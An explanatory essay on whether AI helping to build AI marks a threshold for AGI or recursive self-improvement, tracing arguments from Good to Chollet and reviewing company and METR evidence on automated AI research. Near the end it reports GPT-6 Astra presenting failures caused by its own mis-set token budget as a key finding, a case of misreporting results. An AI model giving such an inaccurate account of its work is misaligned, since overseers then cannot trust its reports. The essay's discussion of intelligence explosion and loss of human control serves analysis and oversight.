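# Is AI That Helps Build AI a Meaningful Threshold for AGI or Recursive Self-Improvement?

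## What does it mean for an AI system to help build AI?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the work of building new AI systems. At the companies that train frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, AI agents write and run code, repair research software and carry out experiments. An agent is a program that uses a language model to take a series of actions toward a goal. The *Technical primer* published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in November 2026 describes a feedback loop that could follow, in which AI systems take on a larger share of the research as they improve, and their findings go into building still better systems.

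People interpret the same facts about AI's role in building AI very differently. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers et al., 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes some observers who see the start of a self-improvement loop and others who see a change as ordinary as the move from machine code to modern programming languages. Much of the disagreement is about which parts of the work AI systems do and how much people still decide.

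### How companies make a frontier model

A language model is a very large set of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the model produces useful output. *When AI builds itself*, from Claude's developer Anthropic, divides the work of building a model into engineering (writing the code, setting up the infrastructure, overseeing the training) and research (deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results, choosing what to try next).

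Building an AI system starts with choosing research directions. A company usually has more ideas than chips to test them on, so someone must decide what to work on in the coming months, such as a new source of data or a change to the model's internal design. This takes research taste, which is judgment about which problems to pursue, which results to trust, and when to stop.

Researchers then turn the idea into an experiment. They often try it on a small model before an expensive one, and they must decide what to compare and which result would count against the idea. Engineers write the code and debug it. Others prepare data by collecting text and images, discarding what is useless, and increasingly generating new material. Some of that material consists of practice environments, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a score. At the workshop, an employee of a frontier company told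 Toner and colleagues that he had used internal AI tools to make about a thousand such environments, far more than he could have made by himself.

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips and lasts weeks or months. The model first learns to predict the next fragment of text, and later phases reward it for good answers and completed tasks. Problems arise during training, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that overseeing a large run can require rules of thumb and improvised interventions. (R&D is research and development.) Staff then test the model for the abilities they wanted and for those they hoped it would lack. They use the results to choose what direction to take next, so the process is circular even when no AI takes part in it.

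Building AI also depends on chips and electricity. Toner and colleagues count the design and manufacture of better hardware as AI R&D, so far as it improves AI, whereas Chan and colleagues describe a pipeline of ideas, experiments and analysis. The difference matters because an AI system that could do every desk job in an AI company would still have to wait for chip factories and power stations, and for the people who build and run them.

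AI progress comes from both more compute and better algorithms, so researchers often combine the two in a measure called effective compute, which is the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency gains from better algorithms. If a company doubles its training compute and also finds a method that needs half as much compute for the same result, its effective compute quadruples.

### A ladder of contribution

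*Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, breaks AI R&D into more than sixty tasks and rates each from 0, where AI adds nothing, to 5, where AI works from end to end with little or no human involvement. At the levels in between, AI assists, collaborates or leads. Anthropic then proposed, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that AI companies publish how much of their R&D is performed by AI. It adopted Epoch's levels for this, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

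Epoch's scale suits a survey of tasks, but a coarser scale that ranks AI systems by how much people have delegated to them is more useful for asking about thresholds.

An AI system can help build AI as a tool that people operate. For example, researchers use language models to judge training data. A person writes the criteria, the model scores a large number of documents against them, and the person decides what to do with the scores. The model saves people a lot of reading but makes no decisions about the project.

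An AI system can help build AI as an assistant that completes set tasks. In April 2026, Claude produced more than 800 fixes at Anthropic that cut one class of software errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer who oversaw the work estimated that it would have taken a person four years. Claude had to work out how to make each fix, but the goal was clear.

**An agent can run a whole experiment.** Anthropic also gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, which was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them, shared their findings and tried again. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's, compared with 23% for two human researchers in about a week. The result did not carry over cleanly to production-size models. Because people chose the problem and wrote the scoring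 rules, the case belongs at this level and no higher.

**A system that chooses what to work on** might read the results of forty experiments, abandon a line of work that the whole company had favoured, and move the computer chips to another project. Anthropic gives a similar decision, what a team should build next quarter, as an example of a question for its most senior staff. Some systems do part of this. AISI writes that AI systems propose and test their own ideas in some projects, though people still set the priorities and judge which ideas to pursue.

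An AI system that produces a successor without people would, given chips and power, design a new model, gather the data, train and test the model, and put it to work on the next one. This remains hypothetical. 凤凰网 reported that in August 2026 none of the AI R&D work that Anthropic measured ran fully autonomously.

The step from running experiments to choosing them may be larger than it looks. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) notes that AI can already improve a program against a fixed score. It also reports a test that gave agents a less defined task, developing a new training technique as good as one in a recent paper that the models had never seen. The best attempts reached 15% of the human technique's gains, even though people had already chosen the goal.

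Set tasks and whole projects also differ in length. The evaluation group METR measures an AI system's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that the system completes half the time. People can hand over more work to a system with a long time horizon, but a long time horizon is weaker evidence about who should choose the work, because the test sets the goal of each task.

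The top of the ladder also includes more than one milestone. In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) proposes that AI R&D is fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%. Cotra calls that figure arbitrary, and describes a much weaker milestone, "adequacy", at which machines can make any progress at all without people. No major sector of the economy has reached adequacy; farming, for example, would stop without people. An AI company that had just reached it would be the first to do so, but its progress without people might still be very slow.

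Two more terms divide the levels into broader groups. In AI-assisted AI development, people build AI with substantial help from AI but still set the goals and accept the results. In automated AI research, AI systems do some or all of the research and engineering themselves, and automation is full when no human researcher is needed. A company can be at several levels on the same day, with one agent running experiments while an employee uses another to look up a command. Averages can therefore mislead, because people are still needed if AI handles 95% of the tasks but the rest are indispensable.

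### The lowest rung is decades old

Software has helped to make software since the 1950s. A compiler translates code a person can read into instructions a machine can execute. Programmers had previously done this by hand, and they called the new method "automatic programming". IBM released its FORTRAN compiler in 1957. In 1962, Timothy Hart and Michael Levin at MIT wrote a compiler for Lisp, long a favourite language of AI researchers, and the compiler could compile itself.

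Chip design has a similar history. Designers have to place many components on a chip and route the wires between them, and by the early 1980s programs were doing much of this. In 1983 Scott Kirkpatrick, Daniel Gelatt and Mario Vecchi of IBM published simulated annealing, a method that shuffles the components at random and gradually settles on arrangements with shorter wiring. Engineers ran layout programs on one generation of computers to design the chips for the next. In 2021 Google researchers reported using a machine learning system to arrange parts of the company's AI chips, though other specialists disputed that it beat older software.

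A compiler is not AI in today's sense of the word, but systems that are AI by anyone's standard have also helped build AI for some time. In Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement,' this physics professor calls* (2026), the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says that developers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the systems that create the next. AI helping to build AI therefore cannot by itself mark a new threshold, because it was happening well before the current debate began. If there is a threshold, it lies in a more advanced form of participation or in something other than participation.

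An AI system could take part in AI development, speed it up, or sustain it without people. Speed is the obvious criterion for whether a system helps build AI, but a system can meet it without being able to continue the work alone. Compilers took part in AI development and sped it up by making programmers far more productive, but they never came close to sustaining it, because a person had to write the next program.

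Researcher uplift, the factor by which AI tools multiply what a researcher gets done in a given time, is different from the rate of progress, which is how fast AI capabilities improve per year. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D*, an essay on the Alignment Forum, measures uplift by how much faster a company's employees would have to work without AI to be equally useful. It cautions that a fivefold speed-up of labour need not make research go five times as fast. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, five of them staff work and five of them waiting for training runs to finish. If AI makes the staff work five times as fast, those five weeks shrink to one, but the waiting still takes five. The project now takes six weeks, which makes it about 1.7 times as fast.

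### AGI, recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosion

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive work. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be and which people the AI must match. Building AI is one demanding kind of cognitive work, and it is still disputed whether a system that is good at it would also be good at the other kinds.

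Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI improves AI, and each improvement raises the capacity to make the next one. AISI uses the term only for a process that needs no human intervention, but Fortune reports that some companies apply it to any process in which AI helps produce better models.

An intelligence explosion is rapid, compounding growth in AI capability driven by AI's own work on AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good coined the phrase in the 1960s for what he expected to follow the first machine more intelligent than people. An explosion would require recursive self-improvement, but recursive self-improvement would not necessarily lead to an explosion, because each round can also yield a smaller gain than the last until progress stalls.

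### What a threshold is for

A body temperature of 38°C is a threshold in three ways. Doctors commonly use it to define a fever. It is also a sign of infection, though not a certain one. And it calls for a precaution in babies under three months old, whose parents should get medical help at once, before anyone knows what is wrong.

The jobs have different requirements, and the distinction between necessary and sufficient conditions shows how. A condition is necessary for an outcome if the outcome never happens without it, and sufficient if the outcome always follows. Fuel is necessary for a petrol car to run but not sufficient, because the car also needs a working battery. Heavy rain is sufficient to wet the street but not necessary, because a burst water main would also wet it.

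A definition must cover every case of the thing it defines and nothing else. An indicator only has to appear more often when the thing is present than when it is absent. Fever is a useful indicator of infection even though some infections cause no fever and a vaccination can cause fever without infection. A trigger is judged by the consequences of acting or not acting on it. Taking a feverish baby to a doctor is a good rule, even though most feverish babies have nothing serious, because an unnecessary visit does little harm and a missed infection can be fatal. It would be a poor rule if the fever appeared only after treatment had stopped working.

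All three jobs turn up in arguments about AI that builds AI, often in the same paragraph. Someone who says that recursive self-improvement has begun once AI can produce its successor unaided is defining the term, and small choices of wording then matter a lot. Cotra observes that for people who expect powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple the forecast. Someone who says that AGI is near because agents can run whole experiments is treating that ability as an indicator, and has to consider that experiments with clear scores may be easier to automate than most other work.

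A capability threshold, as AI companies and governments use the term, belongs to the third job. It is a stated level of ability or effect that calls for further safeguards. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, Jackson asks how to tell routine AI development from true recursive self-improvement and, separately, which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. The point at which development becomes truly recursive need not be the point at which stronger safeguards are needed. In *What "RSI" means and why some fear it could trigger an AI doomsday*, Scribner (2026) writes that the threshold of recursive self-improvement is no danger by itself, and that the fear comes from its combination with rogue agents and a lack of human control. A cautious company might want its safeguards ready long before that combination could arise.

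AI that helps build AI may therefore be a meaningful threshold for some purposes but not others. For example, an AI system that runs most of a company's experiments under supervision would not meet a strict definition of recursive self-improvement and might provide little evidence about AGI, but it could still be a sound reason to tighten security.

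## Why was self-improvement thought to mark a decisive point?

Computer scientists expected machines to improve themselves long before any machine could. In 1951 Alan Turing described how intelligent computers might learn and become more capable, and thought they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists this among the early arguments and dates I. J. Good's first account of an intelligence explosion to 1959, six years before the version that people still quote.

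### Good's argument

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. The argument takes only a few lines. With the steps numbered and the gaps filled in, it runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is far better than any person at every intellectual activity.
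2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine is therefore far better than any person at designing machines.
4. It can therefore design a machine better than itself.
5. The new machine can do the same, and so can each one after it, until human intelligence is far behind.

The first step is a definition, the second is hard to dispute, and the third follows from them. The fourth needs a further argument, which the philosopher Chalmers (2010) supplied in *The Singularity*. People designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so if it can design a better machine than any that people can design, it can design one better than itself.

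Step 5 also assumes that a more intelligent machine is a correspondingly better designer. Chalmers calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. It could fail through diminishing returns. Suppose the first machine designs a successor 10% more intelligent than itself, the successor's own design is only 5% better, the next is 2.5% better, and the gains keep halving. Every machine is still better than the last, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. The definition of an ultraintelligent machine doesn't rule this case out, although Good wrote that the explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

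I. J. Good thought the decisive point would be the arrival of the first ultraintelligent machine, because ultraintelligent machines, not people, would then design all later ones. This is a very high bar, since the machine must surpass every lawyer at law and every historian at history. Yet only its skill at designing machines matters for the steps that follow.

The argument also runs in only one direction, from superiority at everything to self-improvement. A machine that designs better AI than any person might still be poor at most other things. Good gave no reason to think otherwise, and did not need to, because he started with a machine that could already do everything. His argument makes ultraintelligence sufficient for self-improvement but not necessary, so a much weaker machine might start the same process.

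### Starting from less

In 1985 the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff argued that machines merely equal to people could be enough. To explain why, Chalmers supposes that human-level machines take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the faster computers, they finish the next doubling in one year and the one after that in six months. Any number of doublings would take less than four years in total. This process doesn't require any machine to be cleverer than a person, though physical limits would end it at some point.

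Chalmers argued that an explosion doesn't depend on intelligence. It needs only an ability that systems can use to build other systems with more of it. Programming might be such an ability. If good programs can write programs that are better at programming, then programming ability could explode, in principle from a starting point well below human level.

Other abilities would improve only to the extent that they correlate with programming ability. Chalmers finds such a correlation more plausible for the ability to do science than for the ability to be happy. He leaves open how strong these correlations are, but suspects that enough of them hold to make an explosion interesting. So even a complete explosion in the ability to build AI would not by itself show that the resulting systems had general ability.

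The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in 1998 for a system that starts such a process on itself. LessWrong's wiki entry *Seed AI* describes a program that repeatedly rewrites its own source code without human help and might begin with minimal intelligence. On this account, the threshold is just enough ability for each improvement to make the next one possible.

An optimising compiler, which rewrites programs so that they run faster, falls short of this. If it processes its own code, it produces a faster compiler. But the faster compiler makes the same changes as the old one, so a second round brings no further speedup.

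Yudkowsky did not expect a minimal program to get far in practice. In a mailing-list message, Yudkowsky (2002) guessed that general intelligence would be 80% of the effort of building a seed AI, and self-improvement only 10%. At that time he thought recursive self-improvement would follow from building a capable AI, rather than being an easy way to build one. He expected human programmers to do nearly all the useful work in the early stages, until progress could continue without them, and he thought nobody knew where that point was. The term has therefore covered two different thresholds: the least ability that can sustain improvement, and an intelligence already near or above the human level.

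### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes the Gödel machine, a design for a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite is useful. The paper sets no threshold level of intelligence.

The machine starts with one program that interacts with its environment and another that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what its designers know about the environment, and a formula for the future reward it should maximise. The searcher looks for a rewrite of the machine's code and a proof that making it now will bring more expected reward than leaving the code alone. When it finds both, the machine carries out the rewrite, which may replace the searcher too. Leaving the code alone includes the option of searching for longer, so the proof also shows that the rewrite is better than waiting for another one.

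In a Gödel machine, the threshold applies to each change, which the machine must prove useful before making it. A new Gödel machine could be bad at nearly every task and still improve itself. Chalmers mentions it as a theoretical example of self-improvement below human level, but adds that nobody had built one and that the practical obstacles were large. The main obstacle is the proof requirement, because the machine must skip every improvement it cannot prove useful with its available time and memory, and some useful changes have no proof at all.

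AI companies try changes, test the results and keep what works, without waiting for proofs. This is closer to Schmidhuber's earlier practical systems, which modified themselves, kept the changes that were followed by faster reward and undid the rest. With this approach, companies keep many improvements that a Gödel machine would miss, but also some changes that only look like improvements in the test.

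A Gödel machine can also improve by its own measure without becoming more intelligent. Schmidhuber imagines a task in which the most rewarding policy is to repeat a single action forever, as fast as possible. A Gödel machine with that task might delete most of its software, including the proof searcher. This would be an improvement by its own measure, but without the proof searcher it could never improve itself again.

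### Bostrom's crossover

*Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) placed the decisive point at the "crossover", when the system's own efforts begin to contribute more to its further improvement than the efforts of its developers and the rest of the world combined. After that, each gain in the system's ability strengthens the main source of progress rather than a minor one, so the feedback becomes much stronger.

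The crossover is a lower bar than full automation, since people might still do 40% of the work, and some of that might be indispensable. It is also hard to measure. If a researcher has an idea that no AI system would have had, and an agent then runs hundreds of experiments that no researcher would have had time for, the result depends on both, and there is no obvious way to divide the credit. Counting tasks does not help much, because a thousand small repairs may matter less than one good idea.

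AI's share of the work also doesn't measure the rate of progress. A company that dismissed most of its researchers could pass the crossover the same week, even as its progress slowed.

Bostrom nevertheless expected fast progress after that point. According to Thorstad's *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), one of Bostrom's models implies that intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, is a thousand times greater after 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months. Those figures depend on the assumption that growth keeps accelerating, which cannot be inferred from the system's share of the work.

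### Chollet's objection

In a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", the AI researcher François Chollet argued that intelligence depends on its situation. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a week. A clever person who grew up alone in the jungle would invent little, and people with exceptional IQs do not have exceptional power over the world. In Chollet's view, people's abilities come mostly from language, books, tools and other people. He concluded that an AI system with a superhuman brain would face the same limits, and that no single AI system could build a better one, since it took a whole civilisation to build AI.

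Chollet backed this up with the "no free lunch" theorem, by which no method of solving problems beats chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky's answer, in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), is that the average includes worlds with no patterns in them, and ours has many. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long studied the risks of advanced AI.)

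He gives the example of a rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance of heads at (M + 1)/(M + N + 2), so after four heads in a row, it is 5/6. The rule adapts to any bias and loses very little accuracy if the coin is fair. A person is more general and would also notice a repeating sequence such as heads, tails, tails. So some methods can be more general than others in the actual world, whatever the theorem implies about all possible worlds. This refutes the argument from the theorem, but not the claim about tools and culture.

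The MIRI reply answers that claim with the example of Go. Human players built up their knowledge of the game over generations, and no beginner could reinvent it alone. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and surpassed all of that knowledge in three days of playing against itself. So a single system can sometimes outdo what a civilisation has accumulated.

But Go is a favourable case, because the rules are fixed, a game takes almost no resources to play, and the result is always clear. Mathematics is a harder test. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) lists, among recent AI results, a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how a fluid moves when an outside force acts on it. The proof shows that solutions can break down in finite time. Work at that level counts against Chollet's view that a superhuman brain would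 achieve little more than a clever person. Even so, a computer can check a proof, while no comparable check can establish in advance that a new way of training AI will still work at a hundred times the scale. Finding out takes chips and time, so part of Chollet's point about situation still holds for AI research.

Chollet wrote that human brains had never been a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky guesses that if AI researchers thought a thousand times faster but still had to run their experiments on ordinary computers, progress might be fifty times as fast. This is only a guess, but it allows for a large bottleneck (95% of the extra speed is lost), and the effect is still enormous. Chollet's claim implies that faster thinking would have almost no effect, which is difficult to believe of any research that involves writing software.

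The other half of the objection is that research gets harder. Chollet argued that science advances at a steady pace instead of accelerating because researchers need longer training and work in ever narrower fields. He argued that any self-improving system runs into similar bottlenecks. Yudkowsky broadly accepts this description of recent science but blames human institutions. He adds that people have to learn everything from scratch, whereas software can be copied, and that the world economy has long grown exponentially despite such bottlenecks.

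Thorstad has better evidence for the difficulty than Chollet offered. A billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but to less than one by the 2000s. Research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Bureaucracy does not convincingly explain the decline in chip research productivity, since the industry kept doubling the power of its chips about every two years.

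The chip industry did so by spending vastly more labour and money on the problem. Growing difficulty therefore need not stop progress if the research effort grows quickly enough, and AI systems that can do research would add to that effort. Neither Chollet nor Yudkowsky could settle by argument whether they would add enough in each round, because the answer depends on how fast the difficulty and the effort each grow. Genewein and colleagues expect friction to slow progress eventually, giving an S-shaped curve, but write that nobody knows at what point this will happen. Past growth is a poor guide to that point. Thorstad describes a well-known 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite number of people in 2026.

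### What survives when organisations build AI

Good compared the machine with "any man however clever". That comparison made sense when one person could understand a whole computer, but no single person could build a frontier model. Companies build these models with hundreds of specialists, chips from other firms and the help of earlier AI systems. An AI system might outperform each engineer in a company and still design worse models than the company does.

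This breaks the reasoning behind step 4, which was that a machine can improve on itself because it is a better designer than whoever designed it. The designer is now an organisation, so the machine would have to be a better designer than the whole organisation, not just better than each of its members.

The gap may be smaller than it sounds, because a company can run many copies of one model. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) uses the word "agency" instead of "agent" to include well-coordinated groups. The chess champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves online, and Yudkowsky takes this to mean that human groups lose a lot in communication. Copies of a model might lose less, in which case a population of AI agents could replace the organisation even though no single agent could. Genewein and colleagues similarly describe superintelligence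 as more capable than large organisations of people.

Good's second premise, that designing machines is an intellectual activity, holds for algorithms and experiments but not for the chip factories and power stations that AI development also needs.

A machine does not need to surpass people at every intellectual activity to help improve AI, because people in an organisation can supply whatever it lacks. A system that can only write code may still help build a better model if a researcher decides what the code should do, and the better model then writes better code. Chollet was right that such a loop has been running for a long time. Yudkowsky was also right that the loop's speed matters, and he notes that a nuclear bomb is a feedback loop too. But as long as people are part of the loop, its success is much stronger evidence of what the whole organisation can do than of what the machine could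 do alone.

A machine may also be able to design more than people let it design. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an intelligence explosion is a lack of will, in either people or the machines, to take the next step. In a company, managers allocate the chips and approve the training runs, so a system able to carry on without people might never get the chance. Conversely, managers under pressure from competitors could hand those decisions to a system that handles them less well than their own staff did.

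## Which parts of AI development can AI systems do today?

In late 2026, AI systems do some stages of AI development much better than others. They write most of the code at one leading company and beat skilled people at some experiments with a fixed score. They do much worse at work that no program can score, such as planning a research project. Much of the evidence comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, because they can observe the work directly. The rest comes from outside groups that test the companies' models on tasks of their own.

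### Writing and repairing code

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude's share was in the low single digits.

The 80% figure is a cautious estimate of the share of lines written by Claude. The software that traces lines back to Claude misses some, and the remaining lines include code generated by conventional programs rather than people. Anthropic's leaders have publicly put the share at 90% or more, but they were also counting scripts and experimental code.

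The share of lines of code that Claude writes is a poor guide to the rest of an engineer's job, which includes deciding what the code should do, checking it, and fixing it when it fails. If an engineer spends a morning working out why a training run keeps stalling, and Claude then writes a 300-line fix, all 300 lines count as Claude's. Anthropic's engineers now direct and review code more than they type it, and human review has become a bottleneck.

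An automated Claude reviewer also checks each proposed code change for bugs and security flaws. When Anthropic tried the reviewer on old changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that engineers had missed and that later caused incidents on the company's chat site. Anthropic's staff do not fully agree about the quality of the code Claude writes, but many think it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026.

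Claude has also become better at solving problems that aren't clearly described. In one case, a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude little more than some text about the incident and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the obscure debugging option that caused the crash, then reproduced the crash and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and Anthropic estimates it would normally take two to three days.

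In May 2026 Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended engineering problems, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier. Another copy of Claude graded the sessions and counted one as a success if the agent had clearly done what the user wanted without needing correction. The result depends on how well one copy of Claude can spot another's mistakes. Even in these sessions, an engineer had noticed the problem and decided it was worth solving.

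### Uneven results at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is subtitled "The jagged frontier", a common phrase for how AI systems can be excellent at one task and poor at another that looks no harder. OpenAI estimated how long a person would need for each task that its researchers gave to coding agents, and how often the agents finished without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of two- to four-hour tasks in October 2026, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks, up from 13%.

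The type of task mattered even more than its length. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. A person had set the task in both cases, so who chose the work cannot explain the difference. A more likely reason is that a monitoring agent has done its job once it reports a suspicious reading, whereas serving code has to run correctly and fast on many chips to be useful.

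Because the success rates differ so much, a change in what researchers delegate can move the average even if the agents stay the same. If half of the tasks are monitoring and half are serving code, the agents succeed 52% of the time. If researchers learn from experience and make monitoring three quarters of the tasks, the success rate rises to about 66% with no improvement in the agents. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed what they assign, so part of the rise from 23% to 46% may reflect different tasks rather than better agents. The rise could also understate the agents' improvement, since researchers who trust agents more may give them harder work.

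### Experiments with a fixed score

Every time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. This is a small version of the loop researchers follow when they try to improve a training method.

In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a much stronger model, made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

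Anthropic calls this superhuman, which seems fair within the test, although a researcher with a month instead of a day would presumably get past 4. The speedup of 52 means little outside the test because it depends on how inefficient the starting code was, and engineers have already removed much of the waste from the code that trains frontier models. Anthropic itself cautions against reading it as a real-world training speedup. The comparisons between models, and between a model and a person, are more informative because they all started with the same code.

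AI systems have improved just as quickly at repeating other people's experiments. In CORE-Bench, a model receives the code and data behind a published paper and must rerun everything and confirm the results. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and were close to the maximum score fifteen months later.

Outside evidence supports this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, the models' time horizons reach up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, compared with about an hour in March 2025. The time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months.

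The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. METR calculates a task's length from how long it took the people who completed it, and treats the result as exact even when few people tried or most of them failed. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran METR's analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error as large as the differences between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours.

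Equal multiples in time horizon also don't always represent equal progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means charts overstate some of the early progress, but not the more recent gains, which are all above 30 minutes.

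### A research project from start to finish

Making code faster is a narrow goal, whereas a researcher usually has to work out which approach to try. In April 2026, Anthropic tested whether AI systems could do this in a project on weak models supervising stronger ones. Such supervision matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and a weak model can stand in for the people.

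In the usual form of this experiment, the weak model labels a set of examples, getting some of them wrong, and the strong model trains on those labels. If the strong model simply copies its teacher's mistakes, it ends up no better than the weak model, and that score is the floor. The ceiling is the score of the strong model after training on correct answers. Researchers measure a method by the share of the gap that it recovers:

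share recovered = (score reached − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

If the weak model gets 60% of questions right and the strong model, properly trained, gets 80%, closing 23% of that gap, as the human researchers did, would bring the strong model to 64.6%. Closing 97% of it, as the Claude agents did, would bring the strong model to 79.4%.

The agents worked in parallel for a total of 800 hours and used about $18,000 of computing, or $22.50 per hour of agent work. They designed every experiment themselves.

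The comparison slightly favors the agents. Two people working for a week put in about 80 hours, a tenth of what the agents had, and nobody knows how much they would have achieved with 800. Still, a company can buy another 800 hours of agent work at any time, while it can't hire ten times as many specialists for a week.

The scoring is a more serious limitation. People had written a rubric, so the agents could find out how good an idea was by trying it. Most open research problems have no such score. Supervising a more capable system is especially hard to score in practice, because people would need the correct answers to calculate the ceiling, and they would not have them.

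A fixed score also rewards methods that suit the particular test. This may be partly why the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Human researchers have the same trouble with ideas that work on small models, and they deal with it partly by judging in advance which ideas are likely to work at a larger scale. The experiment did not test how well the agents make that judgment.

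### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested research taste more directly by comparing Claude's judgment with that of its own researchers. It looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which researchers used Claude Code to investigate open-ended questions, such as why a model scored badly on a test. It picked out 129 moments when the researcher chose an unproductive approach but later corrected course. Various Claude models saw the session up to that moment and suggested what to do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's actual choice was better.

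Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

This result doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better research taste than Anthropic's researchers, because the set included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. Similarly, a decent chess club player given a hundred positions in which a grandmaster blundered would often choose a better move, since most sensible moves are better than a blunder, but would still be the weaker player.

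Anthropic ran the same test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. The models' suggestions beat the researcher's move only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's choices are strong four times in five and poor otherwise, these two results imply that the model would have the better idea about 29% of the time. It would win half of all comparisons only if the researcher chose poorly more than two thirds of the time. This calculation is rough because many real decisions are neither strong nor poor, but it gives an idea of how much the result depends on which moments are selected.

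The 20% also answers a worry about the judge. A Claude that simply preferred other Claudes' suggestions would have preferred them in both sets.

The test is still some evidence of progress, because all the models faced the same 129 moments and the later model did better. A model that is right 64% of the time when a researcher is about to waste time could be a valuable second opinion. It could not safely replace the researcher, because no one knows at the time whether the researcher is about to make such a mistake.

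### Work that no program can score

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgment, and models did much worse on them than on coding. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, which is part of AI development. METR's own researchers scored the designs and found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

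Epoch AI got similar results when it tried to automate its own work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. Models had to gather context and use tools as an employee would, and Epoch graded the output against a list of what it expects from employees. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to a model.

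In the October 2026 round, the best two models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. But Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of work, and the requirements the models met may have been the easy ones, so the score does not mean they are 65% of the way to doing the job.

GPT-6 Astra was running a pilot experiment on other AI models and set the token budget, which limits how much text a model can produce, too low. As a result, 22% of the runs ended without an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. An experienced researcher could also set the limit badly, but would suspect the set-up after seeing a fifth of the runs come back empty. Knowing which results to trust is part of research taste, and the lack of it spoiled an experiment that GPT-6 Astra was otherwise able to run.

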